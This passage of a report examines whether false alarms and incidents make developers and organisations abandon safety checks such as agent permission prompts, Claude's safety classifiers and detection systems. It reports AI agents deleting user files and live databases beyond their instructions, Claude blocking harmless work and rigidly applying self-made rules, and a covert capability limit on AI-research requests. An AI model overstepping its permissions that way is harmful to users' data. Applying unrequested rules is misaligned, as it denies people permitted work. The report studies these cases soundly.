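OpenAI's April 2026 account of the same habits gives no percentages for full access, over-broad rules or uninformed approvals. Trębacz and colleagues explicitly attribute only the finding about over-broad rules to OpenAI's internal traffic. They blame the uninformed approvals partly on a lack of expertise, which showing fewer prompts would not fix.

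Researchers outside these companies also found that many people approve actions without checking them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code can't make up for approving actions unchecked, because a command that deletes a database, for example, may leave no trace in the code.

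Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. The volunteers described their own habits and may have overstated how carefully they read.

### The test with a planted command

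To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also had its classifier judge the same commands.

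| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Anthropic published the totals for blocked commands and the number of disagreements in each direction, and the other figures are calculated from those.

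Testers blocked about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests fatigue. But about 83% missed the command even early on, before the study had much time to tire them. They may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts at work, or had no reason to care. The early and late figures also come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant it, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

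The testers had little reason for caution, since they had no files of their own to lose and were paid to complete the work. Developers on a real project have more at stake but may also be in more of a hurry. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything. The detection rate at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers' coding experience also matters, because someone who rarely writes code may not recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in a chart.

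People did much better in an independent experiment with a different design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in a study that took about 11 minutes. One group of 34 participants had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions. On average, they blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond the assigned task.

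In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the prompts were unwanted, and each described in plain language an action such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single command in a session that could include dozens of prompts. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved an extra action because they liked it. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The two detection rates therefore don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that detection depends heavily on how rare bad requests are and how easy they are to understand.

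Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic didn't report how many of the testers' harmless commands its classifier would have blocked. The company was more cautious in its earlier article, where it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

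Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But developers choose their own mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even if the approval prompts work well.

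### Friction, trust or one bad night

Much of this evidence fits the accumulated-friction hypothesis. Anthropic writes that developers face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster, and sometimes bypassed permissions from the start. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

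Growing trust could produce the same pattern. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. In The Greek Courier's reprint, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic said the gradual shift suggested that users' trust had built up steadily, but added that some users may have been changing a default that didn't match their preferences.

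A developer who trusts the agent can have the same settings as one who is fed up with it. Some developers may also have replaced permission prompts with another kind of supervision, since Wu and colleagues note that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more but also interrupt the agent more often.

A gradual rise doesn't rule out the single-failure hypothesis either. Suppose 20% of developers approve everything from the start, and each of the others permanently switches to doing so after one disastrous interruption. If such an interruption happens about once in 2,600 sessions, the share who approve everything would rise smoothly from 20% to 40% over 750 sessions. In an average across users, these sudden switches would look the same as slowly growing irritation.

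A single permission prompt can hold up an agent for hours if nobody is there to answer it. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex's default restrictions often make long background sessions impossible. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of code changes the next morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. With manual approval, a prompt at 10:05 could have stopped the work until morning. A developer who turned on bypass mode after losing a night this way would look the same in Anthropic's figures as one who had grown tired of clicking.

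None of these studies follows a developer before and after a single false alarm that badly delayed their work. The companies may already have the data for such a study. A prompt that waited eight hours for an answer would probably stand out in a detailed log, and researchers could check whether the developer changed permission modes the next morning. They would also need to compare that developer with others who saw as many prompts but never lost a night's work to one.

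### After an unchecked agent destroys data

People who abandon a check after one bad experience might bring it back after a bad experience without it. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had deleted their files or databases while working in Codex. Vaughan (2026) collected some of the reports in a blog post, *The Agentic Blast Radius*. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, said the model had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database after the model ran destructive tests without being asked.

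Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the file deletions on 16 July in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. He said they most often happened in Full Access mode with both the sandbox and the automated reviewer off. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, which stores the location of the user's personal folder, and then mistakenly deleted the personal folder. Vaughan goes further and claims that every reported deletion happened in Full Access mode without a sandbox.

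According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and changing its documentation to steer developers towards safer modes. The article doesn't include how many developers stopped using Full Access mode. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare use of the mode before and after the reports of deleted files, and separate developers who lost files from those who only read about it.

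The best-known earlier case also led the provider to change its platform. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation protects users whether or not they become more careful, so it isn't evidence of whether the deletion changed their behaviour.

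Lemkin had relied on an instruction that nothing enforced. He also hadn't switched off a permission check. Yan describes a similar case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. People who learn from such cases might stop trusting written instructions without becoming any more willing to answer permission prompts.

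There is little survey evidence that hearing about incidents makes people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Careless developers may run into more problems, so this doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. The question about incidents also covered much milder problems than a lost database, such as passwords written into code. However, Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

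People bring back checks for particular tasks even when they haven't suffered a loss. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. The Gusto engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand said the decision depended on how much time he would save and how catastrophic a mistake could be.

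A developer who has lost files may also have good reasons to leave permission prompts off. Shumer's agent was doing a cleanup, so a request to delete a folder might have looked routine, and Anthropic's testers approved most clearly dangerous commands. Backups or a sandbox might protect such a developer better than prompts would. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed, whose agent had once asked to delete the entire C drive, relies on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

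## What happens when users cannot switch off a safety classifier that blocks their work?

A developer who is tired of permission prompts can turn them off, but users can't turn off the classifiers that filter requests to a model, because the provider runs them. A user whose request is blocked can rephrase it, complain, apply for vetted access, or use another model. Vetted access means looser safeguards for people whose identity and work the provider has checked. If false alarms drive people away from a classifier like this, the evidence will mostly be lost customers rather than changed settings.

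The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude, whose classifiers became stricter in the spring and early summer of 2026 and looser from August. Many users described harmless work that Claude had blocked, but there is little evidence of how many left.

### Complaints about Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) called it a meaningful upgrade with better coding, so developers had a reason to put up with some false alarms. According to SC Media, Claude Code users filed over 30 reports that month on the code-hosting site GitHub about harmless content flagged as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy. The flagged content included prompts in Russian and material from a cybersecurity lab. Some users already had an exemption for security work, but the safeguards failed to recognise it when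 those users reached Claude through the API, the interface that other programs use.

Users of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several providers, had similar problems. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one person was blocked while building a work scheduler for an industrial assembly line. A reply on Cursor's behalf explained that the filter was Anthropic's and Cursor could not influence it. Opus 4.7 had stricter cybersecurity safeguards than Opus 4.6, and the filter examined the whole conversation and codebase, so it sometimes flagged harmless messages. Rephrasing a message may not help if something else in the project set off the filter.

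*Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report on the same forum, describes blocks on requests as simple as changing a setting from true to false or writing "Hello, world!". The person who filed it said the error became more frequent even when they repeated the same prompt.

### A deliberately wide safety margin

Anthropic accepted even more false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin also protects against people who try to trick the classifier, because someone who gets slightly past it reaches only requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do damage.

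For Fable 5, Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It went further in biology, deliberately blocking almost every query. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

A blocked request went to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users could have been affected far more than others. An average of 4%, for example, could mean that every user with 25 sessions a week had about one fallback a week, or that one user in 25 had a fallback in every session and the others had none. Anthropic's figure also includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

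Security researchers probably had far more fallbacks than average. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These are defensive tasks, such as working out how an attacker got into a network.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Gizmodo quotes the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's safety, which explained that this safeguard would be invisible and would not hand the request to another model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Fable 5 would instead "limit effectiveness" without telling the user.

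The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to stop refusing such requests altogether. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had built much of its public identity on putting safety first.

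A hidden safeguard is unlikely to drive people away at first, because a user who gets a poor answer has no reason to blame it. But once users learn that it existed, they may suspect it whenever the model makes an ordinary mistake. Something like this seems to have happened in late November, when several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Soha's Vietnamese news report *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* describes how Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also had a contract with Anthropic, built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work from being sent to Claude.

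Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone. He admitted that Anthropic had degraded answers about AI research during Fable 5's first two days, but called this a mistake that the company had quickly fixed. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed some of the recent complaints to overcaution. Arbus said that during long tasks Claude could be too rigid in applying rules it had made itself, and that this also happened in Anthropic's internal work.

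Soha reports that Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, argued that users can't prove sabotage by questioning a chatbot, because it will nearly always apologise even if it made the right choice. But he also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, and his example was the limits the company has acknowledged on Fable 5.2's AI research abilities. The two-day mistake in June therefore isn't the only possible cause of the distrust. If the mistake contributed, its effect lasted more than five months after the fix.

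Users may be less suspicious of a hidden safeguard that doesn't change the answers they get. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitor that has run since June. After answering, Claude writes a short safety assessment that the user doesn't see, and Anthropic can review flagged conversations later. On Fable 5, the monitor found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. It blocks nothing, so a false alarm doesn't delay the user, although Anthropic may keep the conversation for investigation.

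### The June suspension and the stricter classifier

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after it became available, because of US export controls rather than false alarms. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also attributes the outage to the controls.

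The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method reached only the safety margin, because weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not publish how many more.

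These events gave Anthropic a strong reason to prefer false alarms to misses. One reported miss was followed by a worldwide suspension, while the developer with the assembly-line scheduler could only post on a forum. Anthropic's position was much like that of the administrator in the earlier example, who answers for security incidents but not for lost working time.

### Fewer blocks since August

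Anthropic then loosened its classifiers in three steps.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reduction reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Release of Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users |
| November | Release of Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1; about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology |

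The August change came from new rules as well as a more accurate classifier. Anthropic rewrote the list of what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. People could then ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom with far fewer fallbacks. Most of the earlier blocks on such questions had therefore followed the classifier's rules, although users would have seen them as false alarms. The new rules still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

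News reports differ on what the September figure measures. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* describes it as fewer interventions per session for some users, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes it as fewer false positives. The difference matters because a provider can also reduce interventions by letting more dangerous requests through. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the source of the November figures, says that Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's.

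If the September and November figures are comparable, work that triggered 100 cybersecurity blocks in August would have triggered about 40 in September and 16 in November. For biology, 100 fallbacks before the August change would have fallen to 15 and then 9. If cybersecurity and biology accounted for all of Fable 5.1's blocks, the 55% overall reduction in November implies that about three-quarters of those blocks were in cybersecurity. Anthropic measured all of these reductions itself.

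### Was the wide margin justified?

Anthropic's argument is strongest for biology, where misuse could be catastrophic and dangerous work can look like medical research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a malicious user can present dangerous work as ordinary research. As in the earlier calculation, preventing one very large loss can justify many false alarms.

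Lee's experience suggests that this calculation leaves out the harm a classifier can cause by blocking defenders. A security team slowed by the classifier may leave an attacker in its network for longer. The calculation should subtract the resulting harm from the harm the classifier prevents.

How much the defender loses depends on how much better Fable 5 is than the fallback model at the blocked task. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so a defender who used it instead would have lost little. But the block would also have prevented little harm, since an attacker could use Opus 4.8 too. When only Fable 5 can do a task, defenders lose more from the block, but it also prevents more harm. An average across all sessions can't show whether Anthropic blocks the right tasks.

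A safety classifier can drive users away even when the line between allowed and blocked requests is well placed. A biologist bears the full burden of a blocked request but gets almost none of the benefit of preventing a biological attack, just as the developer in the earlier example would bear only 10% of a loss.

### Vetted access

Vetted access is meant to keep safety classifiers from blocking legitimate specialists' work, but few specialists could get it when Fable 5 launched. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was open only to a small group of partners. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already let security professionals apply for exemptions, but only on its Opus and Sonnet models. The exemptions didn't cover what Anthropic classed as prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, which have little or no defensive purpose.

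On 6 October, Anthropic opened three levels of access that include Mythos. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
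| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access covers the kind of work that Lee found blocked four months earlier. Individual applicants need government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also retains data from most participants to look for misuse. A user who gets access this way hasn't abandoned safety features in the sense used here, because identity checks and monitoring replace some of the blocking.

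Anthropic warns that the classifiers may still block permitted security work, even for people admitted to the programme. An organisation that exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access in Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm must apply separately to work for clients. In an October version of the same page, Anthropic adds that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

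Vetted access helps least when a user's work has nothing to do with security, which is also when false alarms are hardest to justify. Applicants must describe their security work, and the developer of the assembly-line scheduler may have had none. Anthropic tells developers that they don't need the programme for everyday secure coding, but the classifier can still block their work. Biologists have to apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, because cybersecurity approval doesn't change the biology safeguards.

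### Did users leave?

The most direct evidence that false alarms cost Anthropic business comes from Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models. He told Axios that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This suggests that the blocks affected business decisions, but Perla described what customers wanted to do, not what they had done. His customers had also chosen a service that makes switching easy, and his company benefits when people use more than one provider.

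The forum posts contain even less information about whether users left. On Cursor's bug form, the person whose "Hello, world!" request was blocked answered "Sometimes" to the question of whether the problem stopped them from using Cursor. The developer of the scheduler received a suggestion to use Opus 4.6 or GPT-5, an OpenAI model, but nothing shows whether the developer switched. Schirano did take steps to keep his work away from Claude, but he did so because he suspected sabotage, not because of a visible block.

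Users can also avoid a classifier by switching to an older model from the same provider. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had no cybersecurity safeguards that blocked requests, so a developer who went back to it would have remained a paying customer but lost the protection. That loss matters less because the older model is less capable, and so less useful to an attacker. The result is similar when a flagged request falls back to a weaker model, except that the provider chooses the model.

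Some blocked users evidently applied for vetted access rather than simply leaving. Anthropic reports that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. It doesn't publish the number of applicants or how many had already moved some of their work elsewhere.

The number of complaints doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly blocks users. Thirty reports could come from 300 wrongly blocked users if one in ten complained, or from 30,000 if one in a thousand did. The number can also rise because Claude has more users or because people have learned where to complain, even if the classifier is no worse. Users who move to another model may never file a report, so complaints could fall as more people leave. Opus 4.7 was available for only about half of April, and some of that month's reports may concern older models.

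### What retention data would show

To find out whether false alarms drive users away, Anthropic would have to compare how long blocked and unblocked users keep using Claude. A simple comparison would be misleading because blocked users are more likely to work in security or biology and may differ in other ways. For example, they may use Claude more, which gives them more chances to be blocked and probably makes them less likely to leave.

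A better method would compare users whose requests only just triggered the classifier with users whose requests almost did. Suppose the classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. Users whose requests scored 0.51 should be much like users whose requests scored 0.49, except that they were blocked. If a larger share of the blocked users has left a month later, the block is the likely reason. Anthropic could then check whether the gap is larger when the block interrupts a long task, as the single-failure hypothesis predicts, or when the user has already been blocked many times, as the accumulated-friction hypothesis predicts.

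A user leaving soon after a block would not always support the single-failure hypothesis. A virologist may need only one fallback to discover that Fable 5 won't help with virology at all. Unlike the random failures in the earlier calculations, this block means that nearly every similar request will probably be blocked too, so leaving at once could be sensible even if the first block wasted only a minute.

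The August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% but did not change the cybersecurity classifier, offers another test. If fallbacks had been driving people away, departures among users who mostly ask about biology should have fallen after 7 August relative to departures among other users. Anthropic could also count how many of the biology users who left before the update came back. Few probably would, because of the hot stove effect, since people who no longer use Fable 5 don't see that it blocks less.

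The other changes are harder to interpret. The stricter classifier arrived on the day Fable 5 returned from suspension, when some users may already have settled on another model. Fable 5.1 came with a 75% cut in the price of reusing information Claude had already processed, and Fable 5.2 was cheaper and faster than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers who stayed after either release may have done so because of the lower price.

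Even complete records from Anthropic would not show when customers keep their subscription but send their most important work elsewhere. A routing company could see some of these moves because it handles requests to several providers. Perla's company may be able to check his remark by counting how often customers send their next request to another provider after Claude blocks one.

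## Do organisations drop a safety system after one public failure?

Four well-known cases suggest that one public failure rarely makes an organisation give up a safety system. In three of them, most or all of the organisations kept the system. In the fourth, Vanderbilt University switched off an AI detector because it expected future errors, not because of one that had made the news.

| System | What it does | Failure | Decision |
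|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's Falcon | Protects computers from attacks | A faulty update took about 8.5 million Windows devices offline in July 2024 | Nearly all customers stayed |
| Omnilert | Looks for guns in school camera images | A false alarm led to armed police handcuffing a student in October 2025 | Baltimore County's schools kept it |
| Turnitin's AI detector | Estimates how much of a student's paper AI wrote | Vanderbilt expected about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year | Vanderbilt disabled it in August 2023 |
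| YouTube's automated filters | Remove videos that break YouTube's rules | Reinstatements of wrongly removed videos roughly quadrupled in spring 2020 | YouTube brought back human reviewers |

None of these is an AI safety tool in the narrow sense, because none is meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Omnilert, Turnitin's detector and YouTube's filters are AI systems that look for dangerous or forbidden behaviour by people. Falcon is security software, and it failed because of a bad update rather than an AI error. An organisation might therefore react differently to a classifier that blocks its own AI agent.

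### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software on 19 July 2024. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike outage is causing businesses to switch security vendors* puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. The outage is a good test of the single-failure hypothesis because it hit many customers at once and was far more disruptive than a blocked command. The security software also caused the damage itself, which is when betrayal aversion should be strongest.

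Yet almost all the customers stayed. CIO Dive reports that CrowdStrike's gross retention was over 97% in the quarter ending 31 October, down less than half a percentage point. Gross retention is the share of subscription revenue left after subtracting what departed customers used to pay, so selling more to remaining customers doesn't raise it.

Some customers may have wanted to leave but had to finish their contracts first. If all contracts lasted a year and renewals fell evenly through the year, only about 28% of customers could have left between the outage and the end of October. A half-point fall in retention would then mean that nearly 2% of those customers, measured by revenue, left because of the outage. If many others had left when their contracts ended, retention should have been worse in later results. But in August 2026, CrowdStrike reported that its retention rates had increased.

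The outage may have done more to put off new business. CrowdStrike (2024) reported that its annual recurring revenue grew by 32% in the year to July 2024. A year later, it reported growth of 20%, which recovered to 25% by July 2026. Growth had already slowed from 35% in October 2023, so the outage may explain only part of the decline.

CrowdStrike also gave customers incentives to stay. It expected these to reduce subscription revenue by about $30 million a quarter, or roughly 3% of its total revenue at the time, according to *CrowdStrike stock rises after better-than-feared results*. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said customers stayed because they realised that CrowdStrike had the best technology in the industry, but some may have stayed because of the incentives.

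Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the industry association Bitkom found a stronger reaction when they polled 331 affected organisations. Techzine's *German report offers insight into major impact of CrowdStrike outage* reports that 62% had suffered crashes on their computers or servers. About 4% of all respondents had dropped their security vendor within two months of the outage, and another 6% planned to.

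This suggests that a single failure is enough for some organisations. But Help Net Security's *Organizations are changing cybersecurity providers in wake of Crowdstrike outage* (2024) quotes the BSI's warning that the survey was not representative. Some respondents were affected only indirectly, so they may have been dropping a vendor other than CrowdStrike. The survey also gives small and large firms equal weight, whereas losing a small customer barely changes CrowdStrike's retention rate.

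### A false alarm that staff had already cancelled

Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, introduced Omnilert in 2023. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was eating a bag of chips outside Kenwood High School. Police pointed guns at him and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

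Staff had already corrected the software's mistake. A timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. and its cancellation by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The Banner reports that the principal had not noticed the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education found that people could miss the text message cancelling the alert if they zoomed in on the image on a phone.

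The school system kept Omnilert and promised annual retraining. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the software "did what it was supposed to do" and rejected the idea of a comprehensive evaluation, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had worked as designed.

The case is a weaker test of the single-failure hypothesis than it first appears, because the hypothesis concerns failures that people attribute to the safety feature, and the school system attributed this one mainly to staff who hadn't followed the procedure. Allen's grandfather blamed the software and believed it was racially biased. The inspector general found no bias, but recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts (fifteen had received this one).

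The school system also kept the software after a second alarm. On 7 November, police searched Parkville High School because of an Omnilert alert and found no threat, according to aggregoctt's *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down another school*. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. If only those alerts count as correct, Omnilert's precision is about as low as a permission prompt's. But trained reviewers took two minutes at most to cancel the Kenwood alert, so most false alarms probably disrupted the school system very little.

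### Vanderbilt's expected errors

Turnitin, which sells software that checks students' papers, added a tool to detect AI-written text in April 2023. Vanderbilt University disabled the tool four months later. The university's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* describes several months of testing and discussions with Turnitin and other universities before the decision.

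Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate below 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% rate could mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year, according to DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin's AI detection feature*. That figure is a forecast, not a count of students wrongly flagged. It also assumes that people wrote nearly all the papers, since only a human-written paper can be a false positive.

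Most of the tool's alarms could still have been correct. If AI wrote 5% of the papers and the tool caught half of those, it would have flagged 1,875 papers correctly and about 710 wrongly, a precision of 72%. Coverity's developers would have considered that just good enough for a code scanner. But a false report from a scanner wastes a programmer's time, while one from this tool could lead to an accusation of cheating. The staff in Baltimore County could see from the camera image that there was no gun, but a teacher has no equally simple way to check who wrote a paper. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin gave no detailed explanation of how the tool decided.

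Other universities reached different conclusions about Turnitin's AI detector. SUNY New Paltz lists it as the tool the campus supports in *Faculty: Turnitin's AI writing detector*. In *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*, the University of Kansas told teachers to treat the detector's results as information, not proof. The error rate alone therefore didn't determine whether a university kept the tool.

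### YouTube's return to human reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on automated filters. It warned that the filters would remove some acceptable videos. According to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*, the company said it had to choose between enforcing its rules too little and too much, and it chose to risk removing too much.

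The removal figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), the numbers of appeals from The Verge Today, and the number of videos reinstated in the first quarter from the marketing blog GiddyUp.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | Over 325,000 |
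| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | Over 160,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |

People appealed slightly less than 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded about twice as often in the second. This suggests that the filters made more mistakes, not just that people complained more. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong. YouTube said that most of the removed videos did break its rules.

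In September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. MyJoyOnline attributes the decision to the filters' lower accuracy. But YouTube kept the filters. It had relied on them more heavily only as an emergency measure and had predicted the drawbacks, so the case is weak evidence of how organisations react to an unexpected failure.

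### What separates the systems kept from those dropped?

The table compares three conditions that could explain the decisions.

| | Falcon | Omnilert | Turnitin's detector | YouTube's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main alternative | Rival products | Metal detectors | Teachers' own judgement | Human reviewers |
| Who suffered from errors | Customers and people who relied on them | Students | Students | People who post videos |
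| Supplier's response | Apologised, fixed the fault and promised changes | Said the system worked as designed | Gave little detail about how the tool worked | None, because YouTube runs the filters itself |

Who was harmed doesn't explain much about whether organisations drop a system. CrowdStrike's customers suffered from the outage themselves, and nearly all stayed with the company. Students were the ones harmed in both Baltimore County and Vanderbilt, but only Vanderbilt dropped its system.

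How hard each system was to give up fits the decisions better. Vanderbilt could switch off a feature that it had used for only four months and return to its earlier way of working. YouTube already had human reviewers. CrowdStrike's customers would have had to replace security software across their organisations, and a rival's update could also go wrong.

Baltimore County had already tested metal detectors at three schools and found them too expensive and difficult to staff. WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) puts their cost at about $132,000 per entrance. The $2.6 million Omnilert contract would have paid for detectors at about 20 entrances, whereas Omnilert uses existing cameras at every school. The contract also runs until 2027, so the school system had less reason to drop the software in 2025. The renewal decision will better show whether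 it still wants Omnilert.

A good explanation from the supplier may help keep a system in use, but it isn't essential. CrowdStrike discussed its preliminary analyses of the fault with the BSI, and the analyses later became public. By 25 July, according to the company, 97% of Windows systems running its software were back online. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand. The school system kept the software even though Omnilert offered no comparable fix.

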